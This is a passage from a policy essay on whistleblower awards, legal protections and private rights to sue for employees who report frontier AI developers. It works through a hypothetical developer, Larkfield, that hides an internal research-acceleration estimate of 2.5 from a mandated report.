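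An AI office might be able to review tips with a modest staff. Beri and Baker cite Platt's finding that 30 to 50 SEC employees sift through tens of thousands of tips a year. Only a few companies build frontier models, so an AI office should have far fewer tips to review, provided it can quickly set aside complaints about chatbots.

#### Keeping research secrets safe

The 2.5 study could be valuable to Larkfield's rivals and to foreign intelligence services, since it might show which uses of AI speed up research most. An agency that collected such studies from every developer would be an obvious target for hackers.

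The insider could sometimes give the agency only the study's title, date and location, and the agency could then demand the study from Larkfield. She would avoid taking confidential files, and the agency would receive an authentic copy. But if the agency asked for the study by name, Larkfield would know that one of the study's thirty readers had talked. The agency could hide the source by asking for every estimate of research speed since January, ideally from several developers at once. If it feared that Larkfield would destroy the study, it would need her copy or a court order before making the demand.

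A small group inside the agency could read the technical material on computers with no internet connection. Staff who had read it should have to wait before taking a job at a rival developer. The office should refuse model weights, because nobody needs them to check whether a study is missing from a list.

Federal law already protects people from trade secret claims when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. An AI law could include this protection in the notice that developers give their staff. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals in autumn 2026 shows how risky it is for researchers to guess what they may share and with whom.

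### If the agency does nothing

An award from an agency depends on the agency's interest in the case, which can change with the government. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (March 2026) observed that the current administration had generally reduced enforcement and de-emphasized whistleblower awards, although the SEC and the Justice Department had signaled that they would police conduct involving AI. Because an award may take five years, an insider also has to guess the next administration's priorities.

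A right to sue would reduce that dependence. The agency could have, say, 180 days to investigate. If it declined or missed the deadline, the insider could file a sealed lawsuit for the penalty and keep a share, much like a relator. This would also avoid the problem in *Simoneaux*, where the relator had to treat a possible fine as an existing debt, because Congress would have expressly allowed a private person to seek the fine.

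A mistaken engineer's suit could force Larkfield to spend years defending an honest estimate, and the trial could reveal how its research works. Congress could limit the right to sue to insiders with firsthand evidence, require a technical expert to review the complaint before the company has to answer it, and let the government stop a suit that threatens national security. The constitutional objections to qui tam suits would also apply.

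As a milder remedy, Congress could let the insider ask a court to order the agency to decide, without letting her pursue the penalty herself. That would stop an agency from ignoring a tip, but it wouldn't help if officials misunderstood the 2.5 study and closed the case.

### Who wants awards and who relies on protection

Beri and Baker make the most developed case for an AI award. They draw partly on Givati's finding that the best reward rises with the wrongdoer's gain from breaking the law and with how much the whistleblower personally loses by reporting. They expect both to be unusually large in AI. They also advise legislators to move gradually, because companies could use a very generous program as an excuse to resist audits. They know of only one other paper devoted to whistleblower policy for AI, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), which they describe as more theoretical than theirs.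 Congress has come closest to an AI award with the chip export bill, which wouldn't cover developers' safety reports.

Most other proposals would protect whistleblowers but not pay them. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, call protections "light-touch, innovation-friendly interventions". The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* notes that protections also have a political advantage, because people who fought bitterly over a California AI bill in 2024 could still agree on them. A program that might pay an employee $60 million would be much harder to agree on.

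Whistleblower protection can also cover dangers that no law forbids. Sayidali and colleagues stress this because many of the most serious risks from frontier AI aren't yet illegal. Awards are calculated from sanctions, and there is no sanction without a violation. The same argument currently applies to acceleration, since a developer can lawfully omit that figure from its reports.

Some of the evidence for protecting whistleblowers supports paying them just as well. The Institute for Law & AI points to the SEC's whistleblower program to show how valuable insiders' tips are, but the SEC has paid those insiders more than $2.2 billion. Ganz and Koch write that whistleblower protections surface 40 percent of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5 percent for internal audits. That figure appears to describe how frauds came to light, so it doesn't show how many would have stayed hidden without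 legal protection.

Ganz and Koch don't propose an award, but they would ideally give the fines for retaliation to the employee who suffered it. If a legislature combined this with the fine of 1 percent of revenue that Gitau and colleagues suggest, an employee at a company with $50 billion in revenue could receive up to $500 million, far more than any award in the earlier table. This would give the developer a strong reason not to punish her, but if it didn't retaliate, she would receive nothing for her information.

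### Larkfield under three laws

Suppose Congress requires developers to list their internal estimates and sets a penalty of $1 million a day. Larkfield reports 1.3, leaves the study that estimated 2.5 off the list, and doesn't correct the report for 200 days. A research manager has the study and knows that executives accepted it. In every version of the law, protection cuts her expected loss from $3 million to $1.5 million.

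| | Protection only | Agency award of 30% | Agency award and a right to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her expected award | Nothing | $4.2 million | $5.9 million |
| Her expected loss | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $1.9 million |
| Moral motive she needs | $1.5 million | None | None |
| If the agency ignores her | The report stands | The report stands | She can sue |
| Her identity | Confidential | Confidential | Known if she sues |

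With protection but no award, she reports Larkfield if correcting the record is worth at least $1.5 million to her. Someone like Kokotajlo would probably do it. A manager who thinks the figure is wrong but not especially harmful would keep quiet, and nobody would trigger the large penalty that Larkfield could face.

An agency award is enough to persuade even the indifferent manager, although she might first want to know how the agency sets the percentage. At 10 percent, her expected award would be $1.4 million, slightly less than she expects to lose. She hires a lawyer, reports anonymously and gives the agency the study's title and date. If the agency's staff are too busy or don't see why the missing study matters, her report has no effect.

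The right to sue lets her pursue the case if the agency doesn't investigate her tip. The figures in the last column assume that the agency investigates half of such tips. If the agency doesn't investigate hers, she sues and has a 10 percent chance of proving the violation. If she proves it, the government has an 80 percent chance of collecting. This raises the overall chance of a collected sanction from 10 to 14 percent. But a lawsuit would reveal her name, so the table assumes that her chance of retaliation rises from 60 to 90 percent if she sues. Even after paying her lawyer a third of the award, she would expect to gain more than she loses.

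All three laws would protect her if she had reasonable grounds for her report but turned out to be wrong. She would receive no award under any of them if Larkfield had listed the study and honestly explained why it preferred 1.3.

The advantage of an award disappears if the penalty is SB 53's single fine of $1 million. Even without the SEC's threshold, the right to sue would add only about $8,000 to the whistleblower's expected award, but $375,000 to her expected loss.
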